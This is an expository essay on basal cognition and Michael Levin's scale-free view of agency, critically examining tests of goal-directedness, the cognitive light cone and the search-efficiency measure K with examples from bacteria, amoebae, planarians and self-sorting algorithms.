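# Agency at Many Scales: Basal Cognition from Cells to Collectives

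## What the view claims and where it came from

Basal cognition is the study of memory, learning, valuation and decision in organisms that have no nervous system or a very simple one, such as bacteria, slime moulds and plants. Some biologists and philosophers combine it with a broader thesis, the scale-free view, which holds that goal-directed competence comes in degrees, that it appears at many levels of organisation, from cells through tissues to animals and swarms, and that no single level is the true level of agency. The best-known defender of the view is Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University. In the thin sense that most parties share, an agent is a system that acts to bring about some states rather than others, but they dispute how much more agency requires.

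Planarians, a group of small flatworms, make a good test case. If an experimenter cuts one in two, the front piece grows a tail, the back piece grows a head, and each reshapes its old tissue until it is a small worm of normal proportions, when growth stops. This end state is roughly what an engineer means by a goal, a state that a system tends to reach and restore by correcting its own errors, with no conscious purpose implied. The goal is hard to assign to a single cell, which has no head and so can hardly check itself for "one head and one tail". Nor can it belong to a whole worm, since the old one is gone and the new ones do not exist yet. That leaves the fragment's cells acting together, unless the regrowth is only chemistry and the goal belongs to nobody. According to Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, most biologists would say it belongs to nobody and that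 the worm results from many cells following local rules. Levin himself says that the cells together are the agent.

### Three separate claims

Levin's answer draws on three claims that usually travel together, though a person can hold any of them without the other two.

One claim is that agency comes in degrees. Levin argues for this first from evolution, in which he says parents without any cognition never had offspring with real cognition. His second argument is from development. Levin (2023) points out in *Bioelectric networks* that each person began as a quiescent egg cell and slowly became an adult who can reason about imaginary universes. His third is from engineering. Laboratories can now couple living neurons to robots in almost any proportion, and he asks what percentage of living cells a hybrid would need to have real cognition. These arguments count against a sharp line, but they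 do not show that every point on the continuum has some agency. A quantity can rise smoothly from zero, and a gradual cause can have an abrupt effect, as when steadily cooling water freezes. Levin replies that nobody has yet proposed a convincing line, which is fair but mostly shifts the burden of proof.

A different claim is that agents exist at several nested levels at once, so that a dog is an agent made of cells that are also agents. This is independent of the claim that agency comes in degrees. Someone who accepts degrees but not nesting could hold that a bacterium has a little agency, a dog has a great deal, and the dog's liver has none. Someone could also accept nesting but hold that agency is all or nothing, and that the dog and its cells both have it.

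The remaining claim, that no level is privileged, is best developed in a principle about causes that the physiologist Denis Noble calls biological relativity. *Biological Relativity Requires Circular Causality but Not Symmetry of Causation* (2019) states that no level of an organism has causal priority *a priori*, meaning before anyone has done the relevant experiments. The argument is that differential equations can describe how the components of a system change, but they have no particular solution without initial and boundary conditions, which reflect the system's history and surroundings. *The principles of systems biology* (2026) presents biological relativity as the main one of eight principles and the other seven as following from it.

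Noble's principle concerns causes, and a scientist could accept it while denying that there are goals at any level. The moon raises tides on the earth, and the pull of those tides slowly drives the moon into a wider orbit, but these effects don't show that either has a goal. One can also believe that many levels are real and still prefer one. Noble and Ellis do this in *Biological relativity revisited*. They treat all levels as equally valid causally in physical interactions generally, but argue that when conscious organisms make rational choices, meaning and values are the preferred causal origin. The absence of a privileged level also doesn't mean that agents are nested inside other agents. Each system might be an agent at only one level, which varies from case to case, such as the cell in an amoeba and the colony in honeybees. Levin therefore needs further evidence to extend the idea from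 causes to agents.

### Agents, collective agents and aggregates

An aggregate, such as a heap of sand, is a set of interacting things that has no goals beyond those of its members. A collective agent has at least one goal that belongs to the whole, which requires something to bind the members together. Levin's criteria are stricter. He says a compound agent, which he calls a "Self", pursues goals, owns memories that join separate experiences, and learns from reward or punishment, all on a scale that none of its parts could manage alone. His example is a rat that learns to press a lever for food. Cells in the paw touch the lever and cells in the gut receive the nutrient, but no cell does both, so only the whole rat can connect the two events.

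*The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (Levin, 2019) describes a case closer to the flatworm. In an early embryo, cells on either side of the midline switch on left-specific or right-specific genes, which later put the heart and other organs in their proper places. Experimenters can disrupt this process so that the outcome becomes random. If each cell then took on an identity independently, the tissue would be a speckled mix of left and right. Instead, all the cells in a region adopt the same identity, and only the region's identity is random. This is good evidence that the cells act as a unit. It is weaker evidence of a goal, because the atoms in a cooling piece of iron also settle on a common magnetic direction, and few people would call the iron an agent. The flatworm also corrects itself, returning to a particular form from many different starting points.

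### From animalcules to basal cognition

*Basal cognition* (Lyon and Cheng, 2023) begins its history with Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who in 1683 reported "animalcules" moving in the plaque from his own teeth. In *The Psychic Life of Micro-Organisms* (American edition copyright 1888), the French psychologist Alfred Binet held that psychological phenomena begin among the lowest beings and belong to all living matter, and he accepted that this made him a vitalist of a sort. Early in the twentieth century, the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings took a more cautious approach, describing what the lower organisms do but setting consciousness aside because he thought nobody could verify a statement about it either way. According to Lyon and Cheng, behaviourism and the limits of the microscope then ended psychology's interest in microbes.

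Binet's successors needed a way to talk about purpose without a vital force, and they found one in engineering. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", which tied purposive behaviour to negative feedback, in which a system uses its own error to steer toward a target. It became one of the founding papers of cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela instead described a living thing as a system that continually produces itself, and treated cognition as part of that process. An ordinary thermostat meets the cybernetic criterion but not Maturana and Varela's, because it doesn't produce itself. The two traditions still lead researchers in different directions.

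Cognitive science, meanwhile, had taken the computer as its model. In the 1970s researchers worked out how bacteria navigate chemical gradients, and in 1980 the biochemist Daniel Koshland proposed bacteria as models for studying behaviour and even neurons. Hardly anyone in cognitive science adopted the proposal. *The biogenic approach to cognition* (Lyon, 2006) attributed this neglect to method. Pamela Lyon, a researcher at the University of Adelaide, called the usual approach anthropogenic because it takes human cognition as the paradigm and derives a general concept of cognition from it. Her biogenic alternative starts from the conditions of life and asks what organisms do that might require cognition.

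Lyon's later definition of cognition follows from that starting point. She defines it as the mechanisms, sensory and otherwise, by which an organism gets to know features of its surroundings, values them and deals with them to its advantage in order to meet the needs its existence depends on. The most basic of those needs are survival, growth and reproduction. By this definition, all living things have cognition, including bacteria.

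The field got its name at a workshop in Austria in 2018, and two theme issues of a Royal Society journal followed in 2021. Lyon, Keijzer and colleagues (2021) introduced the issues with *Reframing cognition*, which breaks cognition into a toolkit of capacities, such as perception, memory, learning and decision making, that researchers can study more or less separately. Lyon and Cheng call basal cognition "a method, not a kind of cognition": researchers find the simplest organism that has a capacity, extract the principles, then test them on more complicated organisms. In *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025) count this approach as an advantage over the long philosophical search for a single mark of the cognitive. They also report that sceptics doubt whether "learning" in a bacterium is what psychologists mean by the word.

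Lyon's definition is about organisms, so it easily covers a bacterium but not obviously a patch of skin or half a flatworm, let alone a robot. Levin went further in 2019, in the paper with the embryos. He proposed "scale-free cognition", in which the size of the goals a system can pursue marks the boundary of an individual, whatever the system is made of. He assumed that every capacity has simpler ancestors, that a metaphor is justified if it leads to new research, and that "goal" has its cybernetic meaning. A researcher can study basal cognition without holding the scale-free view.

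A year later he wrote *Cognition all the way down* with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had long argued that one may treat a system as having beliefs and desires whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. Dennett called this the intentional stance. Levin and Dennett (2020) argued that biologists had been too cautious about such language, and urged them to treat cells and tissues as "agents with agendas", even if unthinking ones. In a passage that the website Mind Matters (2020) quotes, they rank minds by the scale of their goals. A single cell's goals are about the size of a cell, and tissues, brains, animals and anthills can pursue larger ones.

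### The tenets of TAME

Levin's 2022 paper, which he calls TAME for short, is the fullest statement of the view. Its core tenets restate the claim about degrees and add that a mature theory must cover agents of any origin and material, whether evolved or engineered, living or software. In TAME, pursuing goals is the core of being an agent, and agents nest, overlap, compete and cooperate. They are also less permanent than they look. A caterpillar's brain, for example, is drastically rebuilt as it becomes a moth's, yet some of the larva's memories survive. TAME defines intelligence as skill in moving through a space of possibilities toward better regions without getting stuck. The space may be the ground an animal walks on, the shapes a body could take, or the genes a cell could switch on.

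Levin also proposes that a larger agent influences its parts by changing which moves are easy for them. The parts do whatever is locally easiest, which serves the larger goal even though they know nothing about it. He says this is why anyone who looks closely enough at a decision finds only mechanism.

The view's central tenet is that how much agency a system has is a question for experiment, not philosophy. Levin arranges systems along an "axis of persuadability" according to the easiest effective way to change what they do. A mechanical clock has to be physically altered. A thermostat needs only a new set point, its target temperature, and the person changing it need not know how the heating works. Animals respond to rewards, and people sometimes respond to arguments. Trainers have taught pigeons to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts, which nobody could do by steering the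 birds' neurons one at a time. A vacuum flask keeps soup hot and lemonade cold, but Levin does not credit it with knowing which is which, because that idea improves no prediction and helps nobody build a better flask.

This method is in slight tension with the claim that no level is privileged, because experiments that compare ways of predicting and controlling a system may well find that one level works best for a given system and purpose. The claim is easier to defend as a rule about where inquiry should start, which is also how the 2019 paper on biological relativity presents it for causes. It is also hard to say what one level's success would show. Levin, in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* (2025), treats both cognitive and mechanical terms as proposals for how to interact with a system, and denies that either kind states what the system really is. On that reading,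 "the fragment has the goal of becoming a whole worm" means that tools made for goal-directed systems work well on the fragment. A laboratory can test that claim, but it is more modest than the phrase "mind everywhere" suggests.

### Function and consciousness

The view is mainly about function, meaning what an outside observer could measure of a system's ability to sense, store, compare and bring things about. Saying that a flatworm fragment has a goal therefore doesn't imply that it has subjective experience. In 2019 Levin made no claims about consciousness apart from a few closing remarks, and in 2022 he described TAME as addressing "functional aspects only" and as compatible with several theories of experience.

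He does not keep the two entirely separate, however. Later in the 2022 paper he suggests, provisionally, that consciousness also comes in degrees, that systems which act in the space of body shapes may have a minimal amount of it, and that perhaps nothing in the universe lacks it completely. He thinks that gathering particles together does not in itself increase consciousness, so a rock is probably no more conscious than its particles, but that biological organisation amplifies whatever consciousness is there. He admits that many readers will dislike these conclusions, and doubts that anyone can say anything definitive about consciousness from the outside. The rest of his view does not depend on these suggestions.

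Levin also allows that TAME's biological hypotheses can be separated from its "minds everywhere" commitments. One hypothesis is that a pattern of voltages across a flatworm's tissue helps determine how many heads a fragment will grow. An experimenter can test this by altering the voltages and counting heads, and someone who thinks it absurd to speak of a tissue's memory can run the same experiment and accept the result. Equally, the head count alone cannot show that "memory" is the right word for what the voltages do.

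## How to tell whether a system has a goal

A household thermostat set to 20 degrees measures the temperature of the room and compares the reading with that set point. If the room is too cold, it turns the heating on and keeps measuring until the room reaches the set point, then turns the heating off. This cycle is a test-operate-test-exit loop. Levin takes it as the basic form of goal pursuit because it can run on many kinds of sensors and effectors, at many scales.

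Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, used feedback to distinguish machines with a purpose of their own from machines that only serve somebody else's. People fire guns and make clocks for a purpose, but neither device moves toward a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo does, because signals from the target keep correcting its course. Feedback doesn't guarantee success. If the corrections overshoot, the machine swings further off to each side until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to the effects of disease in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When patients with this disease bring a glass of water to their mouths, their hands swing more and more widely.

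The loop is often hard to find in a living thing because nobody knows in advance which molecules do the comparing. An alternative is to watch how the system responds to an obstacle.

### The same end by different means

The classic version of this idea comes from the American psychologist William James, who compared iron filings with Romeo in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). The filings fly toward a magnet, but if someone covers the magnet with a card, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way. Similarly, air bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an upturned jar, while a frog explores until it finds the rim and escapes. The filings follow a fixed path that may or may not reach the end, whereas for Romeo "it is the end which is fixed" and the path can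 vary.

James also discussed experiments on headless frogs. If an experimenter puts acid on the frog's right knee, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Some physiologists concluded that the spinal cord had intelligence. James declined to judge whether they were right, but he adopted the principle behind their argument, that a system has a mind if it pursues future ends and chooses the means to them. He thought that in an intelligent agent the idea of the end helps to determine the action. Defenders of the scale-free view mostly keep his behavioural criterion but don't require the system to have an idea of the end.

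His examples suggest a perturbation test. The experimenter moves the system away from its supposed goal, blocks its usual route, and sees whether it still reaches that goal.

This test is a good rule of thumb but a bad definition. A frog trying to reach the air will never get there if it is in a sealed jar, so failing the test does not prove that a system has no goal. If we count only the obstacles a system can overcome, everything passes. In *The property of goal‐directedness*, Tugby argues that analysing goals in terms of what a system would do in other circumstances is difficult without running into counterexamples, circularity or triviality. He compares the problem to the one philosophers face in defining dispositions such as fragility.

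### Persistence and plasticity

In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) tried to measure goal directedness rather than define it. They focused on two properties that philosophers had long associated with goals. Persistence is a system's tendency to return to a path toward the goal after a disturbance. Plasticity is its tendency to find such a path from different starting points.

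Their formula for persistence is

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

where *N* is the number of moves the system makes, *G* is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and *R* is the share of moves that would do so by chance. A system that moves at random scores 0 and one that always moves closer scores 1. Plasticity is *Q* = 1/*S*, where *S* is the average amount by which the journey lengthens for each extra unit of starting distance. A system that always travels in a straight line to the goal has an *S* of 1 and therefore a plasticity of 1.

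They applied both measures to films of the bacterium *E. coli* in a narrow channel where a chemical attractant grew more concentrated toward one end. *E. coli* swims straight for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction, and its straight runs are longer when the concentration is rising. Over most of the channel its persistence was only about 0.04, so about 52 of every 100 half-second moves were in the right direction. Its plasticity was 0.714 for one finishing line and 0.502 for another further up the gradient. Both plasticity figures exclude bacteria that never reached the line during filming.

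A person searching by touch for a heat source under a metal plate was more persistent than the bacteria (0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances) but less plastic (0.176). Lee and McShea warn against comparing the two species because the tasks were so different, but they conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components.

### A marble, a thermostat and a bacterium

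The tests give different results for some very simple systems. The entries below for the marble and the thermostat follow from how those systems work, and the entries for the bacterium are based partly on the films.

| System | Feedback loop | Different means to the same end | Persistence and plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble settling in a bowl | None | No, a ridge across its path stops it | Perfect, if the bowl is full of thick syrup |
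| Thermostat | Yes, with a set point | Hardly, since it has no substitute for a broken heater | High, with distance measured in degrees |
| Bacterium climbing a gradient | Yes, but with no fixed concentration at which it stops | To some extent, since its random turns can take it round obstacles | Very low persistence, moderate plasticity |

The marble is a problem for using persistence and plasticity to identify goals. In syrup it doesn't overshoot, so it heads directly for the bottom from any starting point and scores 1 on both measures, far above the bacterium. Philosophers call this the problem of overbreadth. Lee and McShea avoid it by using their measures only to compare systems that people already agree have goals, not to decide which systems have them. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how to tell whether a system has a goal. Many things also count as goal directed under McShea's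 broader theory, in which an external field directs the system toward its goal. McShea (2023) writes in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* that most of the causes biologists have proposed for evolutionary trends would count, though without any intention behind them.

The obvious remedy is to look inside the system. The philosopher Ernest Nagel excluded the marble because its parts do not respond to one another in ways that correct deviations. The marble's behaviour is also passive under the 1943 classification, since all its energy comes from whoever lifted it, whereas a bacterium burns its own fuel. The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected to feedback as a criterion because people have searched for the Holy Grail, which sends out no signals. Set points seem to answer his objection, since a thermostat stores its target temperature and needs no signal from the future warm house.

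A thermostat clearly passes the feedback test, yet most people would say that the goal belongs to the householder. A defender of the cybernetic sense of "goal" can accept that the householder chose the goal and still say that the thermostat pursues it. Some philosophers also require that a system maintain itself to have a goal, which a thermostat does not do.

Perturbing a system also helps to identify which goal it has, even where everyone agrees that it has one. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat's sensor, the heating goes off and the room gets cold. So strictly the thermostat regulates the temperature of its sensor, which usually matches that of the room. Similarly, the bacteria in the films were drawn to a chemical that *E. coli* cannot metabolise, so food was not strictly their goal.

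The bacterium's success in getting past obstacles is also uncertain evidence of a goal, because it tumbles whether or not anything is in its way. James's frog searches by trial and error too, but it starts when it meets the jar. A change in behaviour in response to the obstacle would be better evidence of a goal.

### Persuadability and the observer

Levin's axis of persuadability, which runs from rewiring to argument, gives another reason to separate the marble from the thermostat. He places a system on the axis by how much prediction and control a method yields for the effort and knowledge it requires. An animal trainer, for instance, doesn't need to know how the animal stores its goals. To change where the marble settles, one has to tilt or reshape the bowl, whose wall also guides the marble down. A thermostat's dial is separate from the heater and takes almost no energy to turn. The marble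 therefore belongs with the mechanical clock, at the rewiring end.

The axis owes much to Dennett, as Levin acknowledges. Dennett described three ways of predicting what a system will do, based on its physics, its design, or, in the intentional stance, its beliefs and desires. Levin also asks how to control the system, and he includes many methods between rewiring it and reasoning with it. He thinks an observer can attribute too much agency to a system or too little. Crediting a thermostat with hopes and dreams gains the observer nothing, and treating a dog as clockwork means having to manage every detail.

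The natural objection is that this makes goals relative to the observer. A being that could calculate the path of every molecule in a frog could predict the frog's behavior without mentioning goals. A small child might predict where marbles will roll by supposing that they like to be at the bottom of bowls. If goals are only a convenience for observers with limited knowledge, it is not clear that the frog has any. Levin accepts much of this. He says that estimates of intelligence depend on the observer and reveal as much about the observer as about the system.

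His reply is that prediction and control are still empirical matters. Given what we want to predict and the tools and knowledge we have, which approach works isn't up to us. Nobody can train an ordinary thermostat with rewards, whatever they believe about it. Dennett also argued that the all-calculating being would miss a real pattern. It could predict the frog's path out of each jar but would not notice that all these paths end in the same place for the same reason.

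I think the reply largely answers the charge that goals are a matter of opinion, provided that the prediction concerns new situations. This condition matters because we can always say afterwards that a system wanted to do what it did. The reply is less convincing to someone who thinks that having a goal is a fact about the system alone, because a laboratory that invents a better way to signal to a tissue might move the tissue along the axis without changing the tissue.

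### Numbers that sort themselves

A computer experiment shows how difficult these judgements can be even when the whole mechanism is known. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) adapted three standard procedures for sorting a list of numbers. Normally one central program moves the numbers, but in their version each number, called a cell, follows its own rule. In the simplest procedure, bubble sort, a cell swaps places with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. The researchers also "froze" some cells so that they could not start a swap or, in some runs, could not be moved at all. They ran each condition 100 times.

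The lists with no frozen cells sorted themselves completely, and those with frozen cells ended with fewer errors than the centrally controlled versions. With three frozen cells that others could still push, bubble sort left an average of 2.64 cells out of order.

The more surprising result concerned delayed gratification, Zhang and colleagues' term for when the list becomes less orderly for a while and then improves by more than it lost. The rules include no instruction to backtrack, yet an index of delayed gratification for bubble sort rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. They argue that the list was responding to its obstacles rather than backtracking at random, which makes it more like James's frog than his filings.

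They then mixed cells that followed different rules. Cells with the same rule tended to cluster during sorting, although no cell could detect which rule another was using. The clustering score, the share of neighbours of the same type, began at 0.5 and peaked at 0.72 when they mixed bubble sort with selection sort, in which cells can jump to distant positions. It peaked at 0.65 in a control run for that pair, where the cells were labelled as two types but all followed the same rule. Another mixture showed a larger difference, peaking at 0.69 against 0.57 in its control.

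Some of this looks like a goal in the cybernetic sense. The list reaches the same ordered state from many starting points and gets close to it even with damaged parts. Zhang and colleagues describe the rules as "purely open-loop with no feedback", because no cell checks whether a move had the desired effect. But each cell keeps comparing its value with others and stops when it finds nothing to correct, which is close to a test-operate-test-exit loop. The programmers wrote the rules to sort the list, so this result is unsurprising.

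The backtracking is weaker evidence. The index was already 0.24 when there was no obstacle to go round. For insertion sort, the third procedure, it rose only from 1.1 to 1.19, and for selection sort there was no clear trend. The centrally controlled versions of bubble and insertion sort also showed the upward trend, so the trend does not depend on giving each cell its own rule. More importantly, the retreat exists only on the researchers' measure of overall order, which no cell's rule uses. A cell makes whatever swap its rule allows, and sometimes that lowers the overall score. The frog has to swim down, away from the air it is trying to reach, but a cell's swap never worsens anything that its rule tracks.

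The clustering is even weaker evidence of a goal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it happens because cells with a faster rule reach their places first and so end up together for a time. A second experiment supported this. When they allowed repeated numbers, so that clusters could survive in a sorted list, the clusters lasted in mixtures of fast and slow rules but not in a mixture of two rules with similar speeds. Even so, they describe the clustering as aiming for a specific value. Levin has since gone further, writing as mlevin77 in *Short thoughts on AI alignment* that recent work on minimal computational systems suggests that even simple systems have goals and "intrinsic motivations" that are not in the algorithm in any conventional way.

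A steady value is not enough to establish a goal. When Zhang and colleagues mixed cells that sorted upward with cells that sorted downward, the lists also settled at stable levels of partial order, but this looks like a stalemate between two sets of rules. The perturbation test would be to break up the clusters partway through and see whether they re-form to the same degree. The researchers tracked how the clustering rose and fell but did not try this. Since the rules compare only numbers, there is little reason to expect anything to restore the clusters for their own sake.

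So the sorting study supports the modest claim that simple rules can produce robust and unexpected behaviour better than it supports the claim that new goals appear. It also suggests that reaching the same end despite obstacles is too easy a test unless the experimenter specifies the end beforehand and compares the system with one that has no such goal. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) bases its measure of intelligence, search efficiency, on a similar comparison between a system's own search and a blind one.

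## Measuring the reach and skill of goal pursuit

The size of a system's goals is distinct from its skill in pursuing them. A chess program can be superb at pursuing a goal limited to the board, while a person may spend a lifetime working ineffectively for world peace. Levin measures size with the cognitive light cone, the extent in space and time of the states a system can pursue as goals. He measures skill with search efficiency, which he developed with Robert Chis-Ciure, a consciousness researcher at the University of Sussex. Levin intends both measures to apply to systems of any scale and material.

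### The cognitive light cone

Levin introduced the light cone in 2019 as a diagram with the system at its centre. The vertical axis is time, with the past the system can remember below the present and the future it can anticipate above. The horizontal axis represents all three dimensions of space. The boundary marks the most distant events that the system can measure and tries to regulate. The name comes from relativity, where an event's light cone contains everything that it could affect or that could have affected it, since nothing travels faster than light. Levin suggested that the speed at which information crosses an agent's body might set a similar limit, but left the idea for later work.

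A bacterium has a tiny cone because it only follows the sugar concentration around it. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) describe single cells as having goals measured in microns, with minutes of memory and anticipation. A dog has a long memory but looks only a short way ahead, and Levin thinks nobody could get one to care about what will happen in two weeks or several miles away. Humans remember for up to about a century, plan decades ahead and sometimes pursue goals that will outlast them, such as Pezzulo and Levin's example of stabilising world food prices over the coming century.

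In TAME, Levin explains that the cone's distances show the size of the goals a system can represent and work toward, not how far it can sense. The 2019 definition could suggest otherwise because it mentions measurement. Someone can see the Andromeda galaxy, over two million light years away, without trying to change anything there. Conversely, each cell in the stump of a salamander's leg senses only its surroundings, but on Levin's account the cells together pursue a goal the size of a leg.

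Levin calls the diagram "semi-quantitative". The dog's place on it comes from general knowledge of dogs, not from a measurement. To measure the cone, an experimenter would first have to establish the system's goal, then introduce disturbances at increasing distances and delays. The boundary would lie where the system's response no longer differed from that of a similar system without the goal.

Such an experiment would be hard to interpret. A dog that does nothing about an event in the next town may care about it but be unable to affect it. An organism's effects can also extend far beyond its goals. Ancient bacteria oxygenated the atmosphere, but there is no reason to think this was their goal.

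Another problem with the time axis is that a system can pursue a goal for a long time without looking ahead. Levin credits the body's tissues with a horizon of decades because they repair the body for up to about 100 years. By that standard, a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees for 30 years has a 30-year goal, even though it only ever corrects the present temperature. Giving up something now for a later gain would be better evidence of reach in time, as when a hungry farmer saves grain for sowing.

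In their 2026 paper, Pezzulo and Levin describe the cone as having many more dimensions, including the complexity of the goals, the variety of means available and the range of other beings the agent cares about. These dimensions need not grow together. A honey bee, for example, navigates over long distances but may have little grasp of past or future. Ranking agents overall therefore requires deciding how to weigh distance against time. This is even harder for goals outside physical space, such as a pattern of gene activity. For now, the cone is useful for distinguishing a bacterium from a dog, but not for comparing similar agents.

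### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin start from the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who in 1972 described human problem solving as a search through possible states. They define a problem space as

*P* = (*S*, *O*, *C*, *E*, *H*)

where the letters stand for states, operators, constraints, evaluation and horizon. The table gives a simple example, a walker trying to leave a corridor, next to their descriptions of an amoeba following a chemical and a flatworm regrowing its head.

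| Element | Corridor | Amoeba | Flatworm |
|---|---|---|---|
| States: the configurations the system can be in | 101 positions | About 500 patches of the cell's surface | Cell densities and voltages along the body |
| Operators: the available moves, each with a cost | One step left or right | Pushing out a projection | Cells dividing, migrating and specialising |
| Constraints: the moves that are impossible | No walking through the wall | A limit on membrane tension | Rules of head-tail polarity, among others |
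| Evaluation: how good each state is | Distance from the exit | Energy used for the distance covered | Difference from normal body proportions |
| Horizon: how many steps ahead the system looks | 1 | About 1 step of 0.3 seconds | About 22,000 steps of 1 second |

The horizon could in principle measure the future part of the light cone, and Chis-Ciure and Levin present the difference between the amoeba and the flatworm as a large increase in predictive depth. But the flatworm's 22,000 seconds are the roughly six hours that its stem cells spend in one phase of their division cycle. A process can take that long without involving any prediction, as the setting of concrete does.

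Search efficiency is

*K* = log₁₀(*τ*_blind / *τ*_agent)

where *τ*_agent is the average cost of reaching the goal by the system's own method and *τ*_blind is the average cost of reaching it by moving at random in the same problem space. A system that does no better than chance has a *K* of 0, and each additional unit means that it is ten times more efficient.

Suppose the corridor is 100 steps long, with a wall at one end and the exit at the other. A directed walker who starts at the wall needs 100 steps. A blind walker tosses a coin to choose the direction of each step, except at the wall, where the only way is forward. Moving from the wall to the first position takes one step. Moving from the first position to the second takes three on average, because the walker often goes back to the wall first. The next move takes five, and so on up to 199 for the last. These 100 averages add up to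 10,000 steps for the blind walker, so *K* = log₁₀(10,000/100) = 2.

If the corridor is 1,000 steps long, the directed walker needs 1,000 steps and the blind one a million, so *K* rises to 3, although the directed walker follows the same rule as before. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that *K* controls for the difficulty of the task because directed and blind search both take more steps in a larger space. In the corridor, however, the number of steps grows much faster for the blind walker. Dividing the original corridor into steps a tenth as long also raises *K* to 3. Without the wall, the blind walker can wander indefinitely in the wrong direction, so the average number of steps it needs becomes infinite, and so does *K*.

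### An amoeba and a flatworm

*Dictyostelium* is a soil amoeba that can follow a gradient of cyclic AMP, a signalling chemical. Chis-Ciure and Levin imagine a cell that has to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. They estimate that this would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds by random movement, based on measurements of how quickly real cells spread out, and about 100 seconds if the cell followed the gradient. The amoeba is therefore 150 to 200 times faster than random movement, and *K* is between 2.18 and 2.30. They note that another common formula for random motion would halve the random travel time and reduce *K* to between 1.88 and 2.

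The figure of 100 seconds looks too low. The paper describes the amoeba as pushing out a projection about 3 micrometres long roughly every 15 seconds. If each projection carried the cell forward by its full length, the journey would take 500 seconds, and the amoeba would still be 30 to 40 times better than chance. The calculation also compares only two travel times and leaves out the surface patches and energy costs in the problem space.

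The flatworm figure is far larger and much less secure. It comes from *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria* (2019), in which Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues kept planarians in barium chloride, which blocks the channels that carry potassium through cell membranes. According to the dataset's entry at DDBJ, a Japanese archive of genetic data, this severely disturbed the voltage of the cells in the head, which then degenerated through programmed cell death. About 83% of the worms lost their heads within three days. Still in barium, the worms began to grow new heads after about 15 days. By day 37 these heads looked normal and the barium no longer harmed them.

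The tolerance was reversible, since worms that spent 30 days in fresh water lost their heads again within a day of returning to barium. Emmons-Bell and colleagues also found that blocking chloride and calcium channels let the original heads survive a first exposure, while blocking another family of channels, called TRPM, removed the tolerance. About 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 known coding sequences differed in activity between tolerant and normal heads.

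Levin finds this remarkable because planarians never meet barium in the wild, so they should have no evolved response to it. He also argues that the worms' cells turn over too slowly for natural selection among them to explain the result. In his view, the cells found a few useful changes among an enormous number of possible ones. But TAME also allows for a less dramatic explanation, in which the cells may partly be treating a new problem as an old one and reusing an existing response. Barium depolarises cells, meaning it reduces the voltage across their membranes, and so do some more familiar disturbances.

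To estimate *K*, Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance requires a change in exactly ten of the 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new set every 30 hours, they would need about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds to try them all. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, which is about 10²¹ times faster than blind search, so *K* is about 21. Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate conservative, partly because it limits the blind search to the genes that matter.

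It is not conservative in every respect, because it assumes that only one set of ten would work, and nobody knows how many would. In 37 days the same 100,000 cells could try about 3 million sets. If one set in 3 million worked, a blind search would take about as long as the worms did, and *K* would be about 0.

The number of genes is also uncertain. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, repeated the experiment but analysed each worm separately instead of pooling them. They found only 132 genes whose activity differed between barium-tolerant worms and intact controls. Replacing 2,700 with 132 in the calculation reduces *K* from 21 to about 8. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the earlier one came from heads and the later one from whole worms, and the studies used different thresholds.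 Even so, the estimate can change by 13 orders of magnitude depending on the list of genes, so it cannot yet be treated as a measurement of the worm.

Kapsetaki and colleagues also looked for different solutions in different worms. Ten of the 12 isolated worms had one pattern of gene activity, and the other two may have had a second. This makes it more plausible that few solutions exist, which would support a high *K*. But we would also expect this result if the worms have a ready-made response to this sort of stress and hardly search at all. Following one worm's gene activity from the first exposure to the new head would help to decide between these explanations, but sequencing kills the worm.

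### What K shows about agency

If someone tilts the corridor, a marble rolls straight to the exit and also scores 2, about the same as the amoeba. Molecules can score much higher. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein could not find its folded shape by trying every arrangement. A chain of 100 links with three positions each would take about 5 × 10³⁴ seconds to try them all at ten trillion a second. Many proteins fold in under a second, which gives a *K* of at least 34, well above the flatworm's.

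One could reply that the marble scores 0 under the rules for calculating *K*, but the same reasoning could give the amoeba a score of 0 too. Chis-Ciure and Levin require the blind walker to face the same constraints as the agent. If the slope counts as a constraint that rules out moving uphill, the blind walker also rolls down, and the marble scores 0. The amoeba's internal chemistry makes it push out more projections on the side with more cyclic AMP. If that chemistry counts as a constraint, a "blind" amoeba also follows the gradient, and the amoeba scores 0. It is reasonable to treat the chemistry as part of the amoeba and the slope as part of the marble's surroundings, but one has to make that decision before calculating *K*, so *K* cannot justify it.

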